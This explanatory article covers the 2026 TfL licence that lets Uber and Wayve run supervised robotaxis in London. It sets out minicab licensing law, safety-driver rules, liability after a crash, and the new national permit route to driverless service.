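# Uber and Wayve's Robotaxi Licence in London

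## What did Uber and Wayve get permission to do in London?

A robotaxi is a self-driving car for hire. On 5 August 2026, the American ride-hailing company Uber and the British technology company Wayve announced that Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the city's transport, had licensed a small fleet of Wayve's robotaxis to carry paying passengers. Public rides began on 3 September 2026. Every car has a licensed driver at the wheel, who watches the software and takes over when needed. The permission covers up to 15 cars for one year and requires someone to be in the driver's seat whenever a car is running.

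### The companies, the regulator and the terms

Uber's app matches riders with nearby drivers. The company used to develop its own self-driving technology but dropped the project after a fatal accident on a test drive, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Uber und Partnerfirma bekommen Robotaxi-Lizenz in London*. Since then it has focused on bringing other developers' robotaxis onto its app.

Wayve, one of those developers, started in 2017, has tested on London's roads since 2018, and does not build cars. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2026) that it supplies hardware and software that can make any vehicle autonomous. In London it uses the Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV, fitted with camera pods on the roof and mirrors and with small radar units (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). Wayve calls its driving software the AI Driver.

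Transport for London (TfL) licenses two kinds of car for hire. Only black cabs may pick up people who hail them in the street, and their drivers must first pass the Knowledge, a test that involves memorising a large part of London's street map. A private hire vehicle, or minicab, is a car with a driver that the passenger must book in advance. Booking on a phone two minutes ahead is enough, so every Uber in London is a minicab. The booking must go through a licensed operator, and the operator, driver and vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority, a rule known as the triple lock (Transport for London, 2025).

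Uber and Wayve's London cars are supervised, which means a driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already runs driverless cars, with nobody at the wheel, in a number of American cities. The term "self-driving" can cover both kinds. A definition in the London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026) covers vehicles that can "largely drive themselves without human input", which doesn't specify whether anyone is at the wheel.

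The industry also uses the label "Level 4", from a scale published by the engineering body SAE. The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis* explains that a Level 4 car can handle everything within a defined area without human intervention. The label describes what the car is designed to do, not whether the law allows it to operate without a driver, and a Level 4 car with a safety driver is still supervised.

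### From the 2025 plan to the first rides

Uber and Wayve were partners before the licences, having announced a multi-year collaboration in 2024 to put Wayve's software into vehicles on Uber's platform, according to the University of Cambridge. They announced the London plan on 10 June 2025. GuruFocus' *Wayve and Uber Partner to Launch L4 Autonomy Trials in the UK* (2025) reproduces the announcement, in which the companies promised public-road trials of "Level 4 (L4) fully autonomous vehicles". They had not yet named a carmaker or a date.

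In February 2026, Uber took part in a funding round for Wayve. The press release for that round, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, gave 2026 as the date for a first service in London. Under the plan, Wayve supplies the AI Driver and Uber owns and operates the fleet.

In June 2026 Uber opened an interest list for Londoners who wanted to try the cars. Kaity Fischer, a vice president at Wayve, said the company was ready and needed only a couple of final approvals, according to the news report *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer* (University of Georgia). The companies now said explicitly that a licensed operator would sit behind the wheel at launch, with driverless running to follow "in the future". The 2025 wording had allowed for a safety driver, since a trial of a "fully autonomous" car can include one, but anyone who had read only that announcement could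 reasonably have expected nobody in the driver's seat.

It was not obvious that TfL would license the cars, even with drivers. Its commissioner, Andy Lord, had told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, that no autonomous vehicle yet met the standards for private hire, as reported in TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. By 5 August, inspectors had confirmed that the Mach-Es met all of TfL's policy and safety standards, according to James (2026) in *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London*. The companies did not explain in their announcement what had changed.

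It also did not say how many cars TfL had licensed, beyond "a number". A TfL spokesperson told Bloomberg that the licence covered up to 15 vehicles, on a trial basis, for one year. Bloomberg's report appears in The Star as *Uber, Wayve win licenses for supervised robotaxis in London* (2026). Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's Transport Committee, gave the same figures that day in the Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). She called the approval "not entirely unexpected", and said that her committee still had many questions about how the companies would safeguard passengers and did not expect TfL to agree to fully autonomous running at this stage.

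More than 100,000 Londoners had joined the interest list in the eight weeks before the August announcement, and the companies planned to give some of them early rides over the summer in return for feedback. When the service opened to everyone on 3 September, Uber (2026) put the number of sign-ups at over 140,000. London became Uber's second European city with robotaxis, after Zagreb, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). The Zagreb service had opened a month earlier and also uses safety drivers.

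### What a ride is like

Customers request an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Electric as usual, and the app may match them with a Wayve car if one is free. They cannot order a Wayve car specifically, but they can improve their chances of getting one by opting in under "Ride Preferences" in the app's settings. If they are matched with one, they can switch to a conventional car before the Wayve car arrives.

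The app shows the fare beforehand, and the Wayve car costs nothing extra. One difference is that the app doesn't ask for a tip, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. When the car pulls up, the passenger unlocks the doors from the app. Passengers can use a screen inside to start the trip and see the car's planned path. Wayve (2026) says the screen is available in 64 languages.

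Two days before the launch, journalists rode in the cars around Westminster. A New York Times report, published in The Irish Times as *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), describes a trip past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament. The car went through pedestrian crossings and construction zones while the driver kept his hands on his lap and the steering wheel turned by itself. AFP reporters rode near Big Ben the same day, and their operator briefly took control at an intersection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Two press demonstrations are thin evidence about ordinary trips, but they give a fair picture of how the service works. The software does nearly all of the driving, and the person at the wheel sometimes has to take control.

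The service area is large for a fleet this size. Wayve describes it as anywhere within London except airports. TechRadar's *Uber just launched driverless taxis in London* describes it as "most of Greater London", reaching Bexley in the east, Barnet in the north and a point just short of Rickmansworth in the north-west. The airport exclusion rules out trips to Heathrow and London City, which are both inside the city's boundary.

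The trips run under Uber's private hire operator licence, but sources differ on who owns the cars. The Next Web reports that Uber does, which matches the plan from February. Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026) reports that TfL granted the licences to Wayve, with Uber as the operator, and the August announcement refers throughout to Wayve's vehicles. One possible explanation is that the February plan concerned the mass-produced cars that carmakers are to supply later, and that the modified Mach-Es used in the trial belong to Wayve, but neither company has confirmed this.

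### Twelve cars or fifteen

Reports of the launch differ on the number of cars. *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (CBS News, 2026), The Irish Times and TechRadar all say Uber was rolling out 15, while Reuters reported "fewer than 20". A week after the launch, Kersley (2026) counted 12 in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*. Electrek noted that Uber and Wayve would say only that it was a "small number".

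Most likely, TfL set a limit of 15 vehicles and the companies put 12 on the road in the first days. Some reporters probably mistook the limit for the number of vehicles in use. Kersley's figure is more specific, but it comes from a single article.

Either number is tiny. Kersley compares the 12 cars with the 45,000 other licensed drivers on Uber's London app, or one Wayve car for every 3,750 drivers. A customer who has not opted in could use Uber for years without getting one.

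People on the interest list have better odds, but many would probably still miss out. Waymo's American fleet is a rough guide. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that its nearly 4,000 cars complete more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 125 per car. At that rate, 15 cars would complete about 1,900 rides a week and 98,000 a year. Even if all 15 ran from the first day and every ride went to a different person on the list, around 40,000 of the 140,000 would still be waiting when the one-year trial ended. The real number is probably higher, since Waymo's cars, unlike these, are not limited by drivers' shifts.

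Uber says it will add cars in line with "rider demand, readiness, and regulation". Regulation looks like the first of these to limit the fleet, because the companies can go from 12 cars to 15 on their own but would need TfL to raise the limit before adding a sixteenth. The fleet figures all date from August and September 2026. As of early December, neither company appears to have published newer figures, a count of completed rides, or any change to the service's area or terms.

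### Why "robotaxi licence" misleads

Much of the coverage in August described the news as a licence for robotaxis. The German news agency dpa's headline in Ostfriesen-Zeitung referred to a "Robotaxi-Lizenz" for the two companies, and Ingham's referred to TfL licensing robotaxis. Uber (2026) was no more precise when it told investors on an earnings call that Wayve had "received a permit in the UK". These descriptions could mislead readers into thinking that a British regulator had examined Wayve's software and judged it fit to drive the public.

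Transport for London (TfL) approved the cars as private hire vehicles, not as automated ones, as The Next Web points out, and the approval depends on a qualified driver being present and responsible for the vehicle. In University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at the university's engineering group, welcomes the decision as a step towards "supervised journeys under the existing private hire framework", the same rules that already applied to every other Uber in London. Removing the driver requires a separate national permit, called an automated passenger services (APS) permit, which neither company held when the service began. "That process is still playing out," Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, said in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

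The licensed cars may not be the ones that eventually go driverless. Kendall told Bloomberg that Wayve plans to offer the fully driverless version in vehicles built by Nissan, once it clears the regulatory checks. If so, the Mach-Es are there to gather experience and get Londoners used to self-driving cars, and a later fleet will need its own approvals.

The Next Web calls the service driver assistance "with a very sophisticated assistant", and Russell described the cars as not "actually operating in fully autonomous mode". Both are right about responsibility, because the human driver is responsible for the car throughout the journey, but they understate how much of the driving the car does. Ordinary driver assistance does not take a car across Westminster, including through roadworks, while the person at the wheel keeps his hands on his lap.

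TfL has also capped the service at 15 cars and called its first year a trial, neither of which it normally does with a minicab model. It has said it will "closely monitor" the service and "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised", and it has kept its enforcement powers over the trial.

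## Why must a licensed driver still sit at the wheel?

London's minicab law has no category for a car without a driver. The *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998* defines a private hire vehicle as a car with fewer than nine passenger seats that is "made available with a driver" for hire. Anyone who drives one for hire in London must hold a private hire driver's licence, and the operator commits an offence if the driver doesn't. Uber therefore could not send out a minicab with nobody at the wheel, even if Wayve proved that its AI Driver was safer than any human.

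Before August it was unclear whether a self-driving car could be a minicab. BBC's *London's driverless revolution* raised the question and predicted that any such application would be contentious. TfL replied that private hire licensing was still open to a vehicle that "retains a driver who is responsible for the driving task".

That reply may also explain why TfL licensed the cars after its commissioner, Andy Lord, had seemed to rule them out. OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* quotes him telling the London Assembly that "no driverless vehicle would comply as it stands". If he meant only cars with nobody at the wheel, TfL could license supervised ones without changing its position.

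### The operator: Uber

The first part of the triple lock is the operator's licence, which anyone who takes private hire bookings in London must hold. Under the 1998 Act, TfL must grant one if it is satisfied that the applicant is "fit and proper" and meets any further requirements TfL has set. The agency can ask about convictions, past business activities and, if the applicant is a company, its directors. The operator must record every booking before the journey starts and send only London-licensed cars and drivers.

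An operator's licence lasts up to five years, and Transport for London's guidance for applicants says the holder cannot transfer it. Wayve's cars rely on the licence Uber already had, as the text of TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* makes clear, and the article's headline is therefore wrong.

Uber has nearly lost that licence twice. In September 2017 TfL refused to renew it. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes, how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and background checks, and its use of Greyball, software that could hide the service from regulators. Uber appealed and changed its practices, and in June 2018 a magistrate granted it a 15-month licence.

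TfL refused Uber a licence again in November 2019. A weakness in Uber's systems had let people put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. On those trips, the person at the wheel was not the licensed driver the passenger had booked, which is what the triple lock is supposed to prevent. A magistrate restored the licence in September 2020, this time for 18 months. Uber kept operating throughout both appeals.

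### The driver

A private hire driver must be at least 21, have held a driving licence for three years and be fit and proper. The 1998 Act also requires TfL to check each applicant's knowledge of London and ability to navigate it. TfL can demand a medical examination and ask the police for their observations. Its own rules add an enhanced criminal record check, an English language requirement and a test on safety and equality.

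These checks are still somewhat useful in a Wayve car, because they mean TfL has vetted the stranger who is alone with the passenger. But none of them tests whether a safety driver can watch software drive and notice when it is about to make a mistake, which is how they spend most of a shift. The companies are left to train drivers for that.

Before the launch, the App Drivers and Couriers Union wanted to know whether safety drivers would need a private hire licence and who would be liable in a crash, according to the trade magazine PHTM. The August approval settled the first question by confirming that safety drivers need the licence.

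### The car

TfL must license a car if it is suitable in type, size and design, is safe, comfortable and mechanically sound, has insurance, and could not be mistaken for a black cab. TfL can also add its own requirements. Since 2023, for example, it has required newly licensed minicabs to be capable of running without exhaust emissions, which the electric Mustang Mach-E is.

The equipment Wayve had added was less routine. A TfL spokesperson said in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* that anyone modifying a licensed vehicle needs TfL's approval, and that modifications must "present no additional risk to the travelling public". Radio X reported that TfL said in August that experts had assessed Wayve's changes, including six cameras, and found that "they do not compromise passenger safety".

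That finding concerns the physical car. An inspection of this kind can establish whether the cameras are securely attached and whether the brakes and steering still respond properly to the driver, but not whether the software will notice a cyclist coming up on the inside at a junction. TfL's statement about the modifications does not mention the software's driving, and the 1998 Act does not require TfL to examine it. Human applicants have to show some knowledge of London's streets, but no equivalent requirement applies to the software that does most of the driving.

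The one-year limit on the Wayve cars is the ordinary maximum for a minicab's vehicle licence under the Act. The cap of 15 cars is harder to explain, because each licence covers a single car, TfL must license any car that meets the requirements, and the Act does not mention limits on fleet size. If Wayve presented a sixteenth identical Mustang and TfL turned it down, the owner could appeal to a magistrates' court. I doubt that either company would try, since both will need TfL's consent when they want to remove the driver.

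### The Code of Practice

Private hire law covers carrying passengers. Testing self-driving software comes under general road traffic law and the government's Code of Practice, which the companies say their London trips follow.

Companies do not need a permit to test on British roads. The November 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* sets out three legal requirements: a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. That driver can supervise from outside the vehicle by remote link. The law firm Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026) describes the Code as requiring a safety driver to be present at all times, which is right only if "present" includes a remote operator. In Uber's London service, the driver must be in the seat because of the private hire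 licence.

The rest of the Code is guidance, and much of it concerns the safety driver:

- The driver should watch both the road and the software, and be prepared to take over even if the car gives no warning.
- Training should cover the car's limitations, the hazards it may meet and exactly how control passes between software and human.
- The company should limit shifts to prevent fatigue, monitor whether drivers are paying attention, and consider putting a second one in the car.
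- If the car asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it should be able to slow down, stop or move somewhere safer.

Companies should also write a safety case, a document giving evidence that a trial carries no unreasonable risk, and publish a shortened version. The car should record its speed, steering and braking, whether software or a human is in control, and the time of every intervention, at least ten times a second. The suggested rate rises to 50 times a second from 30 seconds before a crash until 15 seconds after it.

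The Department for Transport revised the Code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), so some of these details may have changed. The essentials probably have not, since *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter that a government official sent to the London Assembly the day before the revision, describes the same combination of a competent driver, training, a safety case and data recording.

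Connick also confirms that the Code is not legally binding, so a company would not commit an offence simply by ignoring its advice on fatigue. After a crash, however, a claimant's lawyer could use that failure against the company, because a court may consider whether it followed the Code. Following the Code does not guarantee immunity.

Following the Code is not enough to let a company carry passengers for money. A trial that does so must also comply with the ordinary licensing rules for passenger services, and in London TfL issues those licences. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) points out that TfL has no say over testing itself. Wayve tested in London for years without needing a TfL licence, but needed one when Uber wanted to sell rides.

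### If the car hits a cyclist

Suppose a Wayve car is taking a passenger across Camden with the software driving. It turns left into a cyclist and breaks her leg. The safety driver has his hands in his lap and does not brake in time.

If the car seriously injured someone, the police would look first at the safety driver. The Department for Transport's Code makes the driver responsible for the car's safe operation even when the software is driving, and TfL licensed the car on that basis. The driver could be charged with causing serious injury by careless driving, which carries up to two years in prison.

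To convict the driver after the car hit someone, prosecutors would have to show that he fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver, which here would presumably mean a competent and careful supervisor. The collision alone would not be enough. The case would be easy to prove if he was looking at his phone. If he was watching the road and the car turned with half a second's warning, he may have committed no offence, and it's possible that nobody did. The car's record of who was in control, and when he intervened, would be important evidence.

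The argument for holding a safety driver responsible is that his job is to watch. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, argued that it is unfair to blame someone for missing something if the law allowed them to stop paying attention (Lewis, 2026, *Driverless cars in London*). A safety driver has no such permission. The objections are that he may have to answer for a mistake he could not have predicted, made by software he did not design, and that people find it hard to stay alert while a machine drives well.

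The companies could also be liable. Under the Code, whoever organises a trial is always responsible for conducting it safely, and health and safety law could apply if Wayve or Uber had trained the driver badly or scheduled excessive shifts. But prosecuting a company is harder. When one of Uber's own test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. English law is different, but I expect the driver would be easier to prosecute here too.

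The cyclist would normally claim against the driver, and probably his employer, and the car's motor insurer would pay. She would need to show that someone was at fault, but not that anyone had been convicted of a crime.

Parliament has already passed a simpler system for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car that was driving itself causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim directly, without an argument over the driver's negligence. But the system covers only vehicles on an official list, which the government has not published, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*. Even a published list probably would not help this cyclist, because the Act treats a car as driving itself only when nobody needs to monitor it.

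If the safety driver did everything right and the software was at fault, the claimant might have to prove her case against Wayve, which would mean arguing about why the neural network steered the car left. The insurer might well settle to avoid that, but she would have no automatic right to payment.

TfL would then have to decide what to do about the three licences. Suspending the car's licence is probably the quickest option. Under the 1998 Act, the owner must report within 72 hours any accident that materially affects the car's safety. An authorised officer who is not satisfied that the car is fit can suspend its licence immediately, until an officer is satisfied that it is. If the problem lay in the software, every car running the same version would have it, and TfL would have to suspend each licence separately, which would be quick with at most 15 cars. Nobody seems to have tested whether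 "fitness", in a law written with brakes and bodywork in mind, includes the way a car's software drives.

The driver's licence is more difficult because TfL generally can't suspend it while it investigates. Transport for London (2025) told the House of Commons Transport Committee that a 2012 court case involving Cardiff's council had ruled this out. TfL has to choose between suspending the licence until a fixed date, revoking it, and waiting for the investigation to finish. It can suspend or revoke the licence if the driver is no longer fit to hold it, normally after 21 days' notice, or immediately if public safety requires it.

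TfL could in theory revoke Uber's licence too, but it would have to show that Uber was no longer fit to operate or had broken its obligations. One collision would be weak evidence of either, and revocation would affect tens of thousands of Uber drivers who had nothing to do with the collision. Uber could also appeal, as it did in 2017 and 2019.

If Transport for London (TfL) concluded that each car needed a second safety driver, it might not be able to require one straight away. TfL says that the 1998 Act does not let it change private hire licences after granting them. Unless the existing conditions already allowed for it, TfL would have to wait until the licences came up for renewal or persuade the companies to agree. Its promise to "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised" is credible if that means taking cars off the road, but it has much less power to change how they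 run.

### Why the companies chose this route

Private hire licensing was the quickest way to start selling rides. Uber already had an operator's licence and a large supply of licensed drivers, so it mainly needed approval for the cars. The alternative was the new national APS permit, which allows trials with or without a safety driver. Applications opened in May 2026, but no operator had finished even the first stage in London by the time Uber and Wayve launched, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* (2026).

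Starting early also lets the companies practise parts of a taxi service that have little to do with driving, such as matching riders with cars and finding legal places to stop. It produces a record of how the cars perform with real passengers and how often safety drivers step in, which could support a later application to run without safety drivers. According to the University of Warwick, its safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir sees that evidence as the immediate value of the supervised stage.

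The Next Web warns against judging the software by the presence of a safety driver, since the law would require one however good the software was. I agree, but the licence doesn't show how good the software is either, because it would be just as valid if the safety driver had to take over on every street.

The route never leads to a driverless car. However many supervised trips Wayve completes safely, its Mustangs would still be minicabs, each with a paid driver.

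## What would it take to run the cars without a driver?

Uber and Wayve would have to operate their cars outside private hire law. Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in force since 15 May 2026, lets companies do that with an automated passenger services (APS) permit. But the permit covers only the business of carrying passengers. The government would also have to accept that the car can drive itself, and TfL would have to agree to the service.

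No company seems close to running cars without a driver in London. None had finished the first stage when The Next Web reported on the September launch, and as of early December none appears to have announced an application or a permit for the city. TfL also doesn't appear to have published a policy on when it would consent.

### What a permit changes

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car carrying passengers under a permit does not count "for any purpose" as a private hire vehicle, a black cab or a bus. The 1998 Act's requirement for a driver therefore no longer applies, and neither does the triple lock. The exemption covers only the areas and vehicles named in the permit, and outside those areas the same car would in effect be an unlicensed minicab.

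Every permit must also require its holder to publish reports on the service, including what it does to protect passengers and help older and disabled people. The government expects the reports to include the number of vehicles, miles driven and passenger journeys, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026).

The pilot period runs until the rest of the 2024 Act takes effect. If a company uses a permit for supervised taxi-like trips during that period, its safety drivers must still hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence, but the licence doesn't have to come from the area where they work. A driver licensed by a council elsewhere in England could therefore supervise a car in London, which the triple lock currently forbids.

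The government chose this rule as a stopgap. Holding the licence makes safety drivers eligible for an enhanced criminal record check. It also brings them under a national register of drivers who have lost a licence or failed to get one. Of the 140 people and organisations who answered a consultation question about these checks, 131 wanted safety drivers to face the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers.

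### How long a permit lasts, and how a company could lose it

*The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) sets out the permit procedure. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), the roads minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the government had made one change to the draft it consulted on, so that emergency services could receive more information.

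A permit can last up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence, but the first ones will last around 12 to 18 months. A company must apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires, so the holder of a 12-month permit would have to apply after six to ten months on the road. If a company applies on time but the decision is late, the permit stays valid until the decision or the five-year limit, whichever comes first.

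The Transport Secretary can change, suspend or withdraw a permit without the company's agreement. The grounds include:

- breaking a permit condition
- a traffic offence that is serious or repeated, or the same offence by several cars
- a false statement in the application, even an innocent one
- a prediction in the application that did not come true
- serious safety concerns, serious disruption to traffic, or an unacceptable delay to an emergency worker.

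The rule about several cars committing the same offence matters more for software than it would for people. If 15 cars run the same software, a single fault could make them all misread a road sign and put the whole service at risk, whereas 15 human drivers would each have to make the mistake separately.

The government must normally give notice and consider the company's response before it suspends or changes a permit. In an urgent case, it can suspend the permit or temporarily change it first and hear arguments afterwards. A driverless service could therefore lose half its area overnight and keep running in the rest. TfL has no equivalent power to change a minicab licence partway through its term.

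Permit holders have less protection than minicab operators if they think a decision is wrong. Uber twice took TfL to a magistrates' court and won back its licence. A permit holder can only ask the agency that made the decision to review it internally, and must ask within 28 days. One technology developer objected to this in the consultation, noting that the Law Commissions had recommended a right to go to a tribunal. The government kept the internal review, calling it proportionate for early deployments.

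### The application, step by step

Two national agencies handle most of the approval process. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) approves new vehicles and would judge whether the car can drive itself. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already monitors lorry and bus operators, handles the permit on behalf of the Transport Secretary. The agencies can assess an application at the same time, so the steps below don't have to happen in order.

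| Step | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| Early talks and a preliminary check | VCA, if it sees too little evidence to proceed |
| Approval of the vehicle as a car | VCA |
| Safety and security evidence, exemption order and self-driving listing | The Transport Secretary, on the agencies' assessments |
| Assessment of the passenger service | DVSA |
| Consultation of police, other emergency services and traffic authorities | DVSA, if their objections persuade it |
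| Local consent | TfL |
| Grant of the permit | DVSA |
| Monitoring after launch | DVSA, by suspending or withdrawing the permit; the Transport Secretary, by revoking the exemption order |

The car first needs the same kind of approval as any other car. The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), warns that vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to be approved under current rules. This should not be a problem for Wayve, which puts its software into ordinary cars.

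The next obstacle is a 1986 rule against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The government expects that driverless cars would break it, so the company needs a vehicle special order, a legal exemption that names the individual cars and sets conditions on their use.

To get the order, the company must show that its software drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. VCA audits how the company develops and tests the software, and assesses its safety case. It then runs its own spot checks on public roads, on test tracks and in simulation. These assessments draw on a United Nations regulation that was still a draft when the guidance came out in March 2026, so the first applicants were preparing evidence for a standard that could change.

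Moving the safety driver to an office would not satisfy VCA. Remote staff may advise the software, for example when a car is stuck, but a car that needs someone watching it and ready to intervene does not qualify. A company could therefore use remote safety drivers in compliance with the Code of Practice for trials and still be far from running a driverless service.

Applicants must also show that they can protect against hackers and rogue employees. That means securing the control room, assessing the risk in each job there and considering criminal record checks for the staff. They also need an incident plan that tells firefighters how to stop the car, get into it and free anyone trapped inside.

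If the car passes, the Transport Secretary can add it to the official list of self-driving vehicles under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

DVSA assesses the taxi business, looking for evidence of adequate money, trained staff, a complaints process, and plans for a breakdown or a threatening passenger. It reads the documents, visits the operation and inspects the cars. Applicants pay no fee during the pilot period. Of the 17 local authorities that answered the consultation question about this, 12 opposed it. Their main worry was who would pay for the work of deciding whether to consent.

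The applicant must also be "of good repute". DVSA may look at whether an authority has modified, suspended or withdrawn the company's operating licences. If Uber applied, it would probably have to explain why TfL refused it a licence in 2017 and 2019. Wayve has no such history, but it has much less experience of running a taxi service. The guidance allows different companies to hold the permit and the exemption order, so Uber and Wayve could divide the work.

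Before granting a permit, DVSA must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities it thinks the service would substantially affect. In London these could include the boroughs. Their objections can lead to delay, extra conditions or a refusal, but none of them has a veto. Emergency services told the government they wanted to know how a car would behave at a temporary cordon, and whether it would stop and block the road if it lost its mobile signal.

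Once the service is running, the company must report collisions, injuries needing medical attention and safeguarding incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. It must also tell VCA about certain software changes before making them. VCA will decide case by case which changes count. Wayve's driving software is a trained neural network, and a long review of every retrained version could delay fixes, but if few versions were reviewed, VCA might end up supervising software quite different from what it tested.

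### TfL's veto

Once DVSA is content for the application to proceed, it asks for TfL's consent, according to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). TfL then has six weeks to give or refuse consent. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, it legally counts as having agreed.

Once DVSA makes its formal request, TfL cannot attach conditions to its consent, such as limiting the cars to night-time. Any negotiation over the fleet, the area or the hours has to happen before then, which is why the government urges companies to approach TfL early. A valid refusal ends the application. The Act gives the company no specific right of appeal, and DVSA's internal review doesn't cover TfL's decision. The company could use TfL's own complaints procedures or, presumably, ask the High Court for a judicial review.

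The Act doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing. The government suggests that authorities might consider:

- local transport policy
- the effect on existing taxis and minicabs
- where cars would pick people up
- what the cars would do between trips.

It adds that authorities do not need to assess whether the car drives safely, because VCA does that. Nothing in the Act forbids TfL from refusing on safety grounds, but TfL would then be contradicting the agency that had tested the car. That refusal would be harder to defend in court than one based on empty cars circling Soho.

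If a company asked to add vehicles to its permit, DVSA would need TfL's consent again, on the same six-week terms. TfL could therefore keep a driverless fleet at its original size, and would have a firmer legal basis for doing so than it has for the present cap of 15 supervised cars.

TfL would have much less control over a service that was going wrong. Today it can suspend a Wayve car's minicab licence. Under a permit, it could only ask DVSA to act. DVSA must normally hear TfL's views before suspending or changing a permit, but it does not need TfL's agreement, and TfL cannot withdraw its consent. One local authority raised this problem in the consultation and asked for local bodies to be able to stop services immediately. The government went ahead without giving them that power.

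TfL might get another chance when the permit came up for renewal. Neither the Act nor the published draft regulations specify whether renewal needs fresh consent, although some consultation respondents assumed it would.

TfL's consent would also cover only London. To take a passenger from Barnet to Watford in a driverless car, the company would need consent from Watford's licensing authority too, because under the Act, a service counts as operating wherever it carries passengers. The government does not expect any cross-border services during the pilot period.

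### If nobody was driving

If the Wayve car that hit the cyclist in Camden had been driverless, it would have had to be on the official list, so the 2018 Act would have applied and she could have claimed directly from the insurer. She would still have had to show that the car caused her injury. To get its exemption order, a company must show that its insurance covers this liability.

The passenger in the back would not be responsible for how the car drives, and there would be no safety driver to prosecute. This leaves a gap in criminal responsibility until the rest of the 2024 Act takes effect.

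Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which was still not in force in June 2026, is meant to fill that gap. It creates two responsible bodies. The first is the authorised self-driving entity, probably the software developer or carmaker, which must ensure the car keeps meeting the legal standard for self-driving. The second is the operator of journeys with nobody in charge, which must detect and respond to problems during a trip. In London, Wayve might take the first role and Uber the second, though one company could do both. The government intends to bring these provisions into force in the second half of 2027.

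Until then, the permit holder and its partners have much the same duties under the conditions of their permissions. If a driverless car stops in a yellow box junction, the penalty notice goes to its registered keeper. If it injures someone, the permit holder must report the accident to the police, as a driver normally would. Careless driving is a driver's offence, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on more general law, such as health and safety law.

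The Act allows DVSA, the regulator, to fine permit holders who break their conditions, but the government will not introduce these fines until the full Act takes effect. Until then, DVSA will have to choose between informal pressure and measures that restrict or shut down a service, which could make it slow to punish small failures. A consultation respondent argued that fines would be a more proportionate response to minor offences than changing a company's permit.

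### Who should decide: TfL or the government?

TfL licenses minicabs in London, but its role for driverless ones is limited to giving consent. Connick, the official whose June letter to the London Assembly set out the government's position, traces this arrangement to the Law Commissions. They thought existing licences were a poor fit for driverless vehicles because the categories start to overlap. A car club rents you a car to drive and a minicab comes to your door with a driver, so a car that comes to your door by itself could be either.

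The Commissions also wanted consistency and expertise. In the consultation, one developer similarly said it was not feasible to design vehicles or software for each city, and another worried that local authorities would repeat safety tests that the Act gives to national agencies. Connick wrote that the government had no plans to change TfL's role, but would keep the system under review as services grew.

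London politicians disagree. The London Assembly's Transport Committee argued for local control in a report published on 12 October, with a press release titled *DfT v TfL* (2026). Three days later, OnLondon commentator Wright (2026) judged in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that the committee had made its case "persuasively".

The government has a strong case about the software. A car that fails to detect cyclists is dangerous in both Camden and Leeds, so it would be wasteful for every council to hire people to check for that.

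National expertise is less useful for deciding how many cars central London can absorb, or where they should wait between trips. TfL knows more about both, which is why the Act gives it a veto. But TfL has to use most of that power before the service starts, when it knows least about the effects. If the cars begin blocking bus lanes in the third month, TfL will have less power to act on what it has learned.

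Giving TfL the power to suspend services would deal with much of this without making it repeat VCA's tests. Companies would probably resist. One developer told the government that an immediate restriction could have "existential repercussions" for a driverless taxi business, and it is unlikely to welcome a second authority able to impose one. But a local regulator can already take minicab companies' cars off the road, and it isn't obvious why a company with newer technology should face less local control.

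### Why is it taking so long?

The government announced in June 2025 that it would bring the permit scheme forward to spring 2026. According to Kersley, it had pledged that London would have robotaxis by then. The Next Web reports that ministers and parts of the industry were still suggesting this spring that driverless cars could carry paying Londoners before the end of the year. A paid driverless service this year now looks very unlikely.

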